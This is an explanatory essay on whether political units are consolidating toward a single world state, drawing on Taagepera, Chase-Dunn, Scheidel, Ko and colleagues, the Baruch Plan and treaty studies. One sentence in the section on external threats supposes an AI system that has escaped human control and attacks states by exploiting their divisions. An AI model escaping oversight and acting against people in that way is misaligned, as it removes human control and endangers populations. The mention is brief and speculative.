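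Conquest did not always create a lasting authority. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia in the United States, left defeated chiefs in charge of their own people. Around 1560 one of these chiefs stopped paying tribute and broke away, and Coosa asked visiting Spaniards to help bring the rebels back under its rule. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced the lesser chiefs with his brothers and sons, whom he could rely on more than men his family had conquered.

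Carneiro and Wright both describe forces that can make political units larger, but their explanations lead to different expectations today. If gains from cooperation are the main cause, growing trade and shared problems should keep the trend going, though perhaps through treaties instead of mergers. If the main cause is conquest of people who cannot leave, conditions today seem to favor further consolidation, since there is no empty land to flee to. But the next states to be conquered would include nuclear powers, which could destroy much of what the conqueror hoped to gain. Carneiro says in the interview that societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty. If he is right, and nuclear weapons have made conquering great powers too dangerous, the number of states could stop falling well before it reached one.

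### Rise, fall and upward sweeps

State sizes have risen and fallen a great deal around the average trend. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, by Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, describes a normal cycle in which the largest state in a region peaks and declines, and then it or another state grows to about the same size. Occasionally a state grows far beyond the old limit. The paper calls this an upward sweep if the new size becomes normal, and a surge if size falls back to the old level.

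They identify five upward sweeps in the network of states that began in Mesopotamia and Egypt. The first produced the Akkadian Empire and a comparably large Egypt, the second the empires of West Asia and the Mediterranean, the third the Islamic caliphates, the fourth the Mongol Empire, and the fifth the modern colonial empires. After the Akkadian Empire fell, about a thousand years passed before Egypt matched its size.

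The Mongol case fits Chase-Dunn and colleagues' definition poorly and, by their own distinction, looks more like a surge. In Taagepera's figures, the largest empire of the late 1100s covered 2.3 million square kilometres. The Mongols reached 24 million in 1309, but a year later their largest successor state had 11 million. Chase-Dunn and colleagues call the conquest brief and say that a trough followed.

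In most of the earlier sweeps, a state on the edge of an older, richer region conquered the states at its centre, as Assyria, Persia, Rome and the caliphates did. Such a state may have an advantage because it does not need to defend its rear, and wars on a cultural frontier may also have made its people more united.

In modern times, no state has conquered the other core states, the richest and most powerful in the system. Chase-Dunn and colleagues argue that the leading powers, first the Dutch, then the British and then the Americans, fought challengers such as Napoleonic France and Germany to prevent an empire over the core. Modern empires mostly took distant colonies instead of conquering their strongest neighbours. The researchers' explanation is that the leading powers made their profits from trade and new technology, so they depended less than older empires on taxing conquered land.

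This is an interpretation of a few wars, not a statistical test, and three leading powers are a small sample. Other historians explain Europe's lasting division by its geography or institutions. A balance of power is also not necessarily permanent. Chase-Dunn and colleagues note that the city-states of Sumer had institutions much like those of modern Europe, where states were supposed to band together against an aggressor. The Akkadian Empire conquered these cities after they had competed for several centuries.

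Still, the modern pattern makes simple extrapolation less reliable, because the size of the largest state used to grow mainly through the kind of conquest that the strongest modern powers have resisted. A world state might have to arise in some other way. Chase-Dunn and colleagues think the European Union shows that a multinational state apparatus can grow out of peaceful politics, though they add that a united Europe would just be a larger competitor for the United States. In the earlier *Global State Formation In World Historical Perspective*, Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2007) consider a global state probable in the long run but say the present system of many states is very strongly established.

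### How much do the ancient figures tell us?

For most of history, the effective number by area depends almost entirely on the size of the largest empire. The Achaemenid Persian Empire held about 5.5 million square kilometres around 500 BC, or 4.1 per cent of the world's dry land. That share alone gives an effective number of about 590 (one divided by the square of 0.041). Taagepera's figure for the period is around 600, so including every other state hardly changes the result. The Mongol Empire at its peak held 18 per cent, which alone gives about 31, compared with Taagepera's figure of 30.

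An effective number of 600 therefore does not mean that the world had about 600 states. Most land lay outside Persia, and by Carneiro's estimates hundreds of thousands of independent communities still existed a few centuries earlier. Squaring the shares also makes the decline look steeper, since doubling the largest empire cuts the effective number to about a quarter. The effective number did fall from a million to 24, but much of that fall comes from the growth of a few very large empires, which get most of the weight in the formula.

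Mistakes about individual empires therefore matter. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, a post on a history blog, argues that one of the empires he listed, that of the Medes, probably did not exist. Taagepera centred it on Iran and gave it 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC, but since the 1980s many specialists have come to doubt that the Medes ruled anything so large. The blogger also added up the areas of the modern countries that Persia once covered and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than the figure Taagepera took from an atlas. If the larger figure is right, the effective number for the date of Taagepera's Persian figure falls from about 590 to about 370.

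Neither error would remove the long trend. Without the Medes, the sharp increase in the size of the largest state would begin about fifty years later, with the Persians. A change from 590 to 370 is less than one halving, and the whole series contains more than fifteen halvings. But because the past figures can change this much, precise dates for a future world state are not very reliable.

Judgements about who controlled a territory can matter even more than measurement. In 900 the caliph formally ruled 6.2 million square kilometres, but Taagepera credits him with only 1 million because the provinces had become independent in practice. But he counts Canada and Australia as parts of the British Empire until they joined the United Nations in 1945, although both had long had their own parliaments and governments. This helps produce the lowest effective number in the series, 9 in 1925. Counting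 the two countries separately raises that figure to about 15.

The decline Taagepera finds in the number of states also depends on a few jumps, which he places around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. He links the first to cities and the second to better ways of governing at a distance. Persian kings gave provincial governors considerable power but used relay stations to keep in touch with them, and Chinese rulers later divided authority over each province among three officials who watched one another. The third jump followed the magnetic compass and, later, the telegraph. Taagepera is not certain that it was a separate jump, and it does not appear in the population figures.

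Between the second jump and the third, the effective number of states fell as low as 30 but repeatedly returned to nearly 1,000 when empires broke up. The largest empire of the late 1100s was less than half the size of Persia seventeen centuries earlier. If a few inventions account for most of the lasting change, the average rate is a poor guide to when the next jump will come. Two intervals between jumps are also too few to establish a regular pattern. A new method of control could unite the world much sooner than 3700, or such a method might never appear.

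Earlier empires could also grow by claiming land that few people lived on. The Mongols took in vast areas of steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Taagepera points out that states have now divided almost all such land, apart from Antarctica, so a state could set a new area record only by taking territory from another state or merging with one. This is a reason to expect the area trend to slow.

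### Larger states have not lasted longer

States have grown larger over time but not more stable. Taagepera measured how long large states stayed above half their peak size. For the 78 major states that had already risen and fallen, the median was 130 years, with no upward or downward trend over five thousand years. Only sixteen states lasted 300 years or more by this measure.

A singleton would have to last much longer than that. If a world state had the same chance of decline every year and a median life of 130 years, its chance of staying above half its peak size for a thousand years would be about 0.5 per cent. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a world state would have no outside enemies and perhaps better surveillance. But anyone who uses history to show that states grow also has to account for how long those states lasted.

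States that expanded slowly tended to last somewhat longer. Taagepera estimates a state's typical duration in years at 25 times the square root of the number of years it took to rise from 20 to 80 per cent of its peak size. By this formula, a state that took 100 years to rise would typically last 250 years. One that took 1,000 years, far longer than any he recorded, would last about 790. The relationship is weak, and extending it so far is speculative, but on this evidence even a very gradual union would not be permanent.

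### Decolonisation and the return of small states

The number of states has risen since the 1940s, against the longer trend. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193. Some of that increase comes from older states that joined late, such as Switzerland, so it overstates the number of new states. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura's count of 76 sovereign states in 1949 is a fairer starting point, and the number has still more than doubled since then.

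The change looks much smaller when measured by area. The effective number of states rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990, and then to 24 when the Soviet Union broke up. Many of the new states were small, and several large ones remain. Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia are among the fifteen largest states in history. Taagepera calculates that the effective number would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India.

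The population figures give more support to scepticism about a single world state. The effective number of states was about 5 around AD 100 and again after 1800, and by 1995 it had risen to 15. Taagepera finds no lasting decline since AD 100, so most of the fall happened in the first three thousand years of the series. Taken alone, the figures since AD 100 give little reason to forecast a single state.

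The effective number of states can rise or fall without any change in borders, and part of the recent increase happened this way. China's share of the world's population fell from 37 per cent in 1800 to 21 per cent in 1995 because other populations grew faster. When one state holds 37 per cent of the world's people, the effective number cannot be much above 7, but when the largest share is 21 per cent, it can be as high as about 23.

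Chase-Dunn and colleagues think decolonisation has partly masked a continuing trend toward larger units. They point out that each leading power was larger than the one before, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, and that international organisations have grown since the Napoleonic Wars. But decolonisation also gave most of the world the sovereign status that European states had long granted each other, which may make conquest harder to justify. Seven or eight decades are too few to show whether decolonisation interrupted the trend or changed it lastingly, because the series contains many longer reversals.

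### Why fewer states need not become one

A fall from 24 states to one is politically very different from a fall from a million to 24, though they look like parts of the same curve. An empire that absorbed thousands of villages did not need the consent of its strongest rivals, but a world state would have to defeat or persuade all of them. When few powers remain, each can see which of the others is a threat, and the weaker ones have good reason to combine. Taagepera's area curve reaches two equal states around the year 3400 and one around 3800, but it does not explain why either of the last two would yield.

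The effective number also becomes misleading as it approaches one. If one state held 99 per cent of the land and a rival held the rest, the effective number would be 1.02, and the world would appear practically united on Taagepera's graph. But if the rival had enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, there would still be no singleton. The formula is useful for long series because it gives little weight to small states, but even one small state that can refuse to obey means there is no final authority.

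Area and population also don't reliably show how much authority a state had within its borders. Taagepera counted a territory as conquered once it began to pay tribute without interruption. A kingdom that paid tribute but kept its own ruler and laws could therefore count as much as a directly governed province. Some of the large units in the data may have been closer to enforced agreements between unequal powers than to states with a final authority.

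The trend is an even weaker guide to whether the world will pursue one set of goals (level 5). Smaller units also combine into larger ones in biology, but the cells of a body usually serve the same organism, while the subjects of an empire often share little beyond their ruler. Persia grew so large partly because its kings let governors run the provinces, and giving local rulers more freedom makes it easier to govern people whose aims differ. If states continue to grow in this way, a world state could have a final authority while almost every disagreement that exists today remains.

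## Comparing unified and divided regions

Medieval western Europe was well connected for its time. Its people belonged to one church, its scholars wrote to each other in Latin, and its merchants traded from Italy to the Baltic, but it had no common government. China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall, is about the same size and repeatedly came under a single ruler. Contact and shared conventions (levels 1 and 2) are therefore not enough to turn a region into one state.

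### Why China reunited and Europe did not

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, report that one authority ruled all the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. China was divided for the other 792 years, but it kept reuniting. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300.

Europe and China had similar histories until about 500. Rome and China's Han dynasty both ruled large empires with taxes, officials and standing armies, and both empires fell apart. According to Koyama (2021), *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, the decisive difference is that nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire in the west, whereas the Sui dynasty reunited China in the sixth century. The historian Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), estimates that Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, while no later power ruled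 more than about 20 per cent.

Scheidel examines seven occasions when someone might have rebuilt such an empire, from the eastern emperor Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century to Napoleon's wars. For each, he asks whether a small, plausible change could have led to lasting domination of Europe, and he concludes that it could not. This is more careful than observing that every attempt failed, but it still depends on his judgement of what counts as a small change.

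Taxation was part of the reason. A new Chinese dynasty could restore the land tax, while rulers in western Europe gradually lost the Roman tax system and had to bargain with their nobles for money and soldiers. The Catholic Church also helped keep Europe divided by playing rulers against one another. An institution that connects a whole region can therefore make political union less likely. The churches of Byzantium and Russia, however, fitted well into empires. Scheidel thinks the western church could interfere because the rulers around it were weak, so Europe's division partly sustained itself.

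### Threats from one side or several

Ko and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on where invaders came from. Mountains, rainforest and ocean protected China on three sides, and every major invasion before 1800 came from the northern steppe. Would-be European empires faced Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and others on several fronts.

Their model, like Alesina and Spolaore's, places a continent on a line. Armies lose strength with distance from the capital, and a state survives only if its taxes cover its defence. This simplified example, whose numbers are not from the paper, shows how the direction of the threat matters. Suppose the continent is one unit long and raises 1.5 in taxes, and an army of strength M costs M² and loses 4t² of its strength at distance t. If the continent is divided, its two states each get half the taxes and do not fight each other.

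| Threat | Who defends | Strength needed at the capital | Cost | Taxes | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, at one end | An empire with its capital at that end | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Severe, at one end | The state nearest the threat | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Milder, at both ends | An empire with its capital in the middle | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | No |
| Milder, at both ends | Two states, each with its capital at its own end | 0.5 each | 0.25 each | 0.75 each | Yes |

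A severe threat from one side favours the empire because it can spend the whole continent's taxes on one frontier. Threats from both sides favour division because one central army has to cover two distant frontiers, but this result depends on slow transport. If armies lost only a quarter as much strength over distance, the empire facing two threats would pay about 0.56 and survive. Aircraft and missiles have made distance matter much less, so having enemies on several sides is a weaker obstacle to large states than it was for Rome.

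Ko and colleagues tested the Chinese half of the argument using records for each decade from 220 BC to AD 1839. An extra nomadic attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point fall in the chance of unity in the same decade and a rise of about 2 points in the next. The small net effect builds up because a united China tended to stay united. In the long run, one more attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 point higher chance of unity, or 8.3 points by another statistical method. China averaged about 2.5 attacks per decade.

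Nomads could have chosen when to attack according to the state of China, so the attacks may not have caused the unity. Ko and colleagues therefore also used droughts and floods, which drove nomads to raid but were beyond rulers' control. This gave a much larger estimate, 20.4 points, but they advise caution because bad harvests could have affected Chinese unity in other ways. They could not repeat the test for Europe because they had only one count of European states per century.

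An outside threat can break up a large state as well as create one. According to Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, the arrival of the Western powers in the nineteenth century threatened both China and Japan, but Japan rapidly unified while China gradually disintegrated. They argue that such a threat pushes small states to centralise but places conflicting demands on large ones.

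China's history also bears on the argument that a singleton without enemies would split into factions. The Qing dynasty conquered the last great nomadic empire in 1755, and its military spending then shrank for about a century. Losing its main enemy did not quickly break up the empire, which lasted until 1912, although it went through enormous rebellions and then faced new enemies from the sea.

### Mountains and farmland

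An older explanation, made famous by the geographer Jared Diamond, is that mountains, seas and forests divided Europe into separate regions. The historian Philip Hoffman objects that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China proper lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and made each one an independent state in 1000 BC. Every five years, neighbouring hexagons may come into conflict, more often where the land is fertile. The state with more productive land is more likely to win and take a hexagon, but rough terrain and extreme temperatures make conquest harder. Hexagons on a state's border can also break away.

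They ran the simulation 30 times up to AD 1500. Their index of unity converts directly into the effective number of states by area. In China this number falls to about two by AD 500 and approaches one by 1500, when it is still about five in Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then removed parts of the geography to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full geography | China unites, Europe stays divided |
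| No barriers to conquest | Europe also unites, but a few centuries later |
| Equally productive land everywhere | Almost the same as with full geography |
| No barriers and equally productive land | Both unite at a similar pace |

Either the barriers or the farmland can therefore make China unite first. They reply to Hoffman that the position of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees separate rich parts of Europe, whereas most of China's mountains lie outside the fertile northern plain, from which one state could overpower the rest.

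The simulation gives only weak support for the idea that modern transport will unite the world by removing geographic barriers. Its formula for secession depends on terrain, so when the researchers remove the barriers, the chance that a hexagon breaks away falls to zero. That version leaves out people who want to leave a state for reasons unrelated to mountains or climate, as many Scots and Catalans do.

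The states in the simulation also cannot plan or form alliances. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect alliances to strengthen their result, because Europe's medium-sized states could combine against the strongest, while the weaker Chinese states had little hope of resisting a power that held the northern plain. The simulation also produces nothing like the Mongol Empire and does not reproduce the slow growth of states in Africa and the Americas.

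China and Europe are too few cases to choose between these explanations. They differed in taxes, religion, neighbours and farmland, and the researchers knew how both histories had turned out before they built their models. China's reunifications were not independent cases either, because each new dynasty could copy earlier institutions. Other regions add a little evidence. According to a review of Scheidel's book in Reason magazine, the Middle East and South Asia fall between the two extremes, and Southeast Asia is the only other densely populated part of Eurasia as resistant to empire as Europe. But unlike the world as a whole, all these regions had neighbours.

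### The American states

States can also unite by agreement. From 1781 to 1789 the thirteen American states shared a Congress that could declare war and make treaties but had no power to tax. It asked the states for money, and they paid only part of it. Any change to the rules needed the consent of all thirteen, so Rhode Island was able to block a proposed 5 per cent duty on imports, and New York later blocked a revised version.

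Congress was too weak to make Britain leave its forts south of the Great Lakes or to stop Spain from closing the lower Mississippi to American ships. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, Congress could barely pay for troops, and merchants helped fund the force that put the rebellion down.

The new Constitution avoided the veto by taking effect once nine states had ratified it. Two states were still outside when George Washington became president in 1789. Rhode Island joined in 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Most of the states had thus set up a common authority first and then made it expensive to stay out. A group of countries could try the same with a world state, but some of the countries that stayed out might have nuclear weapons, which would make them harder to pressure than Rhode Island.

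The new government could tax citizens directly, and in 1794 Washington led militia against farmers who resisted a tax on whiskey. The Americans had formed their union by agreement, but they disputed whether a state could leave it until the Civil War of 1861–65, which killed more than 600,000 people and settled that the union had final authority.

### The European Union

The European Union's 27 members have given it sole authority over tariffs and trade agreements, competition rules for their common market, and monetary policy in the countries that use the euro. They pass most other EU laws with the support of at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the population, so a government may have to apply a law it voted against. Decisions on foreign policy, defence, taxation, the admission of new members and the long-term budget still generally require unanimity.

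The EU's regular budget is about 1 per cent of its members' combined income, while their own governments spend almost half of that income. The US federal government spends more than a fifth of American income. The EU has no army and relies on national courts and police to enforce its laws.

The EU can still punish a member. In 2021 its Court of Justice fined Poland a million euros a day for disobeying an order about the discipline of judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The EU could collect the fine without force only because it owed Poland money. This method would be much less effective against a country that received little from the budget or was ready to leave.

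In 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the EU. Britain left in January 2020 under a treaty clause that gives every member the right to leave, and nobody threatened to keep it in by force. But leaving was slow and expensive. Britain agreed to pay its share of earlier commitments, and Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods so that its border with Ireland can stay open.

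Brexit and national vetoes over defence suggest the EU is further from a regional version of Wendt's world state than he thinks. The EU has common authority over trade and several other matters, but its members can still take back their powers, so on the largest questions it remains an agreement between independent states (level 3).

### Would the world need an enemy?

The political scientist William Riker argued in his 1964 book *Federalism* that federations are bargains between politicians. Some want to control more territory without conquering it. Others accept a loss of independence because they face a military or diplomatic threat, or see an opportunity they could not exploit alone. Riker thought these conditions were necessary and that every federation he studied had met them.

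Riker's theory fits the American case fairly well, since Britain and Spain still held land around the new states. It fits less well where a state becomes a federation to avoid breaking up. Alfred Stepan, another political scientist, pointed out in 1999 that India, Belgium and Spain gave their regions more power to hold together. But a world state would have to bring separate powers together, which is the kind of union the theory explains best.

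Even a serious threat may produce only an alliance. In 1952, with the Soviet Union as a common enemy, six western European countries signed a treaty to create a joint army. The French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954, and western Europe kept relying on NATO, its alliance with the United States. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden joined NATO but kept their own governments and armies. If an alliance provides enough protection, its members have little reason to merge their governments or armies.

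It is hard to find a threat that could unite the whole world. A hostile country unites its opponents, which leaves two blocs instead of one. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that human differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened the planet, but no such threat is known. An independent colony on Mars might one day frighten everyone on Earth, though it would be tiny at first.

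Natural dangers lack some of the features that made the steppe so important to China. Nomads kept returning because they could retreat where no Chinese army could catch them. An asteroid might threaten everyone, but a single rich country could end the danger by paying to deflect it. Climate change lasts much longer, but it harms some countries far more than others, and a country that refuses to help still benefits from what the rest do. An AI system that had escaped human control would be more like a military enemy, since it could attack repeatedly and exploit divisions between states. Even then, states might choose to form an alliance rather than unite under one authority.

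### What unity costs

Unity can save money and prevent wars. In Ko and colleagues' model, without an outside threat, an empire needs no army, but rival states still arm against each other. The model also predicts that an empire like China's would have lower taxes and, in peacetime, faster population growth.

A united region can suffer larger disasters than a divided one. By rough estimates, five wars in China before 1750 each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, although European states fought each other more often. The worst Chinese wars involved the collapse or near collapse of a whole empire. In the model, rival states protect more of a region because the armies they keep against each other can also stop invaders.

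Bostrom's main worry about a bad singleton is that it would remove the safeguards that other states provide. In East Germany, for example, about three million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. West German television then showed those who remained how their neighbours lived, and in 1990 the richer West absorbed the East. Under a bad singleton, there would be no better-run country to take in those who leave, show people a better life, absorb the failed state, or supply new technology and ideas. These safeguards can also fail in a divided world, as in North Korea, which has lasted for decades next to a much richer rival.

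Bostrom also lists the cost of extra layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the gains from coordination, and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can still fight back. He adds that trying to prevent one could be costly and risky.

Hanson worries instead that a world government might be too competent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world, so a world government based on one probably wouldn't last long. But he has proposed another form, futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy worked, it could make a world government practical and durable. A world government whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals, while its culture slowly changed in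 ways that led to extinction.

Hanson explains the mechanism in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. In the past, governments were too weak to control most of life, so groups competed, and harmful customs tended to disappear along with the groups that held them. Better government lets a society avoid this competition and keep its mistakes for longer. Hanson still expects a good result in the long run, because well-governed places with sound goals could thrive while others declined. But this requires more than one government, because a single world government with bad goals would have no better-governed neighbour to replace it.

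In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online exchange, one participant similarly argues that only competition keeps large organisations working well. The other replies that a well-built world government could survive without competition. The first points out that survival is a low standard, because a government can last a long time while serving its people badly.

Competition between states corrects mistakes, but it also does terrible harm. The two world wars, both fought between independent states, killed tens of millions of people. In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), the historian Ian Morris argues that conquest created larger states, which eventually made their inhabitants safer and richer. According to *Reason*, this is almost the opposite of Scheidel's argument.

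Europe could learn from its divisions partly because its wars usually left some states intact. The Thirty Years' War devastated much of Germany while Amsterdam prospered. A large nuclear war might leave no region intact, since smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on every continent. A divided world would then have the same weakness as the old Chinese empire, in which one failure could bring down everything.

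## Treaties, international bodies and cities since 1945

In June 1946, less than a year after dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to hand the technology over to a world authority. This was probably the closest the great powers have come to a single top-level authority (level 4), though it would have covered only atomic energy. Governments have since signed treaties on many subjects, from whaling to landmines. The question is whether any of them has taken the world beyond enforced agreements between independent powers (level 3).

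### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in a speech reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with the mining of uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it needed to know as much as any violator to detect violations.

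The Authority's ownership of the plants was meant to make inspection easier. If states ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. Under Baruch's plan only the Authority could run dangerous plants, so anyone else running one would be a clear warning. The plants would be spread around the world, and Baruch admitted that a state could seize those on its own soil. He thought it might then have a bomb within 12 months.

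Baruch therefore wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible for each of five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The UN Charter allows any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto a punishment, but Baruch insisted that the veto should not protect anyone who broke the atomic agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

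The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study on which Baruch based his plan, had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised Baruch's veto clause as "unrealistic". The criticism had some merit because the Authority would have had no army. Punishing the Soviet Union would have required the other powers to impose an embargo or go to war, and they could have refused. The Authority would have had the final say over mines and reactors, but no power of its own to stop a strong state from seizing them.

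Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, described it in a telegram as an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two plans put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors before the Americans gave up their bombs, while Gromyko's would have had the Americans give them up before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

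Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the commission approved the plan's main principles on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined". The superpowers had conflicting interests around the world, their distrust of each other had grown since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

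Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. They also found that a frightening technology can win official support for plans that would normally seem naive, although some of that support is cynical. Bostrom is therefore right that shared danger creates a demand for authority, but in 1946 the same danger also made each side more afraid of being deceived. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, the UN commission closed in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957.

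### The Montreal Protocol

States had far more success with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they later agreed to end it. Every UN member has since joined. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.org article otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

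The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. The ban later extended to products containing those chemicals. Each new member shrank the market open to countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after members had agreed on the fund.

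Members of the Montreal Protocol have mostly dealt with breaches through funding and public embarrassment. When Russia missed its deadline for ending CFC production in the 1990s, foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Neither case involved an international enforcement agency, and none seems to have been necessary.

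Ozone depletion was unusually well suited to a treaty. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting its own production even if other countries did nothing. Fossil fuels have many more producers and are much harder to replace. A large country that gives them up pays most of the cost, while everyone shares the benefits.

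### Nuclear non-proliferation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which eventually took the place of the Baruch Plan, lets the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

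It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Many countries never wanted a bomb. American protection gave others less reason to build one, and in the 1970s American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. But inspections under the treaty make it harder to build a bomb in secret, and a country that trusts its neighbours not to build one has less need of its own.

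India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions but could not make North Korea disarm, and in 2024 Russia's veto ended the work of the experts who monitored those sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Council's approval. In practice, enforcement is left to independent states and is very unequal, because the powerful ones decide whom to punish and can each protect their friends.

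### How well treaties work on average

Three famous cases could easily mislead. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues collected every quantitative study they could find of the effects of treaties between more than two countries. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview about the project, they searched some 24,000 records and found 224 studies. About 82 gave enough detail to combine their results, and these covered 53 treaties.

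Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect when the researchers combined the studies in each field. Poirier and Hoffman add in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices, perhaps because repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing and risk little by violating the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which has no provisions on children, was associated with less child labour.

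Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers had already said in their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by field and by enforcement, so they did not simply search the data until a pattern appeared.

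Trade treaties have an advantage in enforcement because the injured country can impose the penalty itself. If a country breaks the rules of the World Trade Organization, the country it has harmed may win permission to raise tariffs on the offender's goods by an amount equivalent to the harm. But the system still depends on its strongest members. The United States has blocked new judges for the organisation's appeal body, which now has none and has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore often avoid a binding ruling by appealing.

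Averages like these have several weaknesses. States choose which treaties to sign, and those willing to accept penalties may be the ones that already meant to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. The study compared very different outcomes by converting each result into a Z-statistic, an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. A large study of a slight effect can therefore score higher than a small study of a big one. Treaties in a field with few good studies can also appear to have no effect, and an average can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol among failures. The 53 treaties are a tiny and far from random share of the more than 250,000 that exist.

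Two other findings count against the idea that treaties gradually turn into government. First, studies found that treaties had larger effects at signing than later. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, reports no effect when treaties became legally binding. Talking to each other may therefore influence governments more than the resulting law does. Second, treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have less effect, possibly because everyone present had to agree to the wording.

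### Withdrawals and new treaties up to 2026

A state that can leave an agreement keeps the final say, and several states have recently left agreements. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. In the same month, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris agreement was made. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined the treaty.

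New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for regular inspections, although inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. No successor was ready, so for the first time since the early 1970s no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

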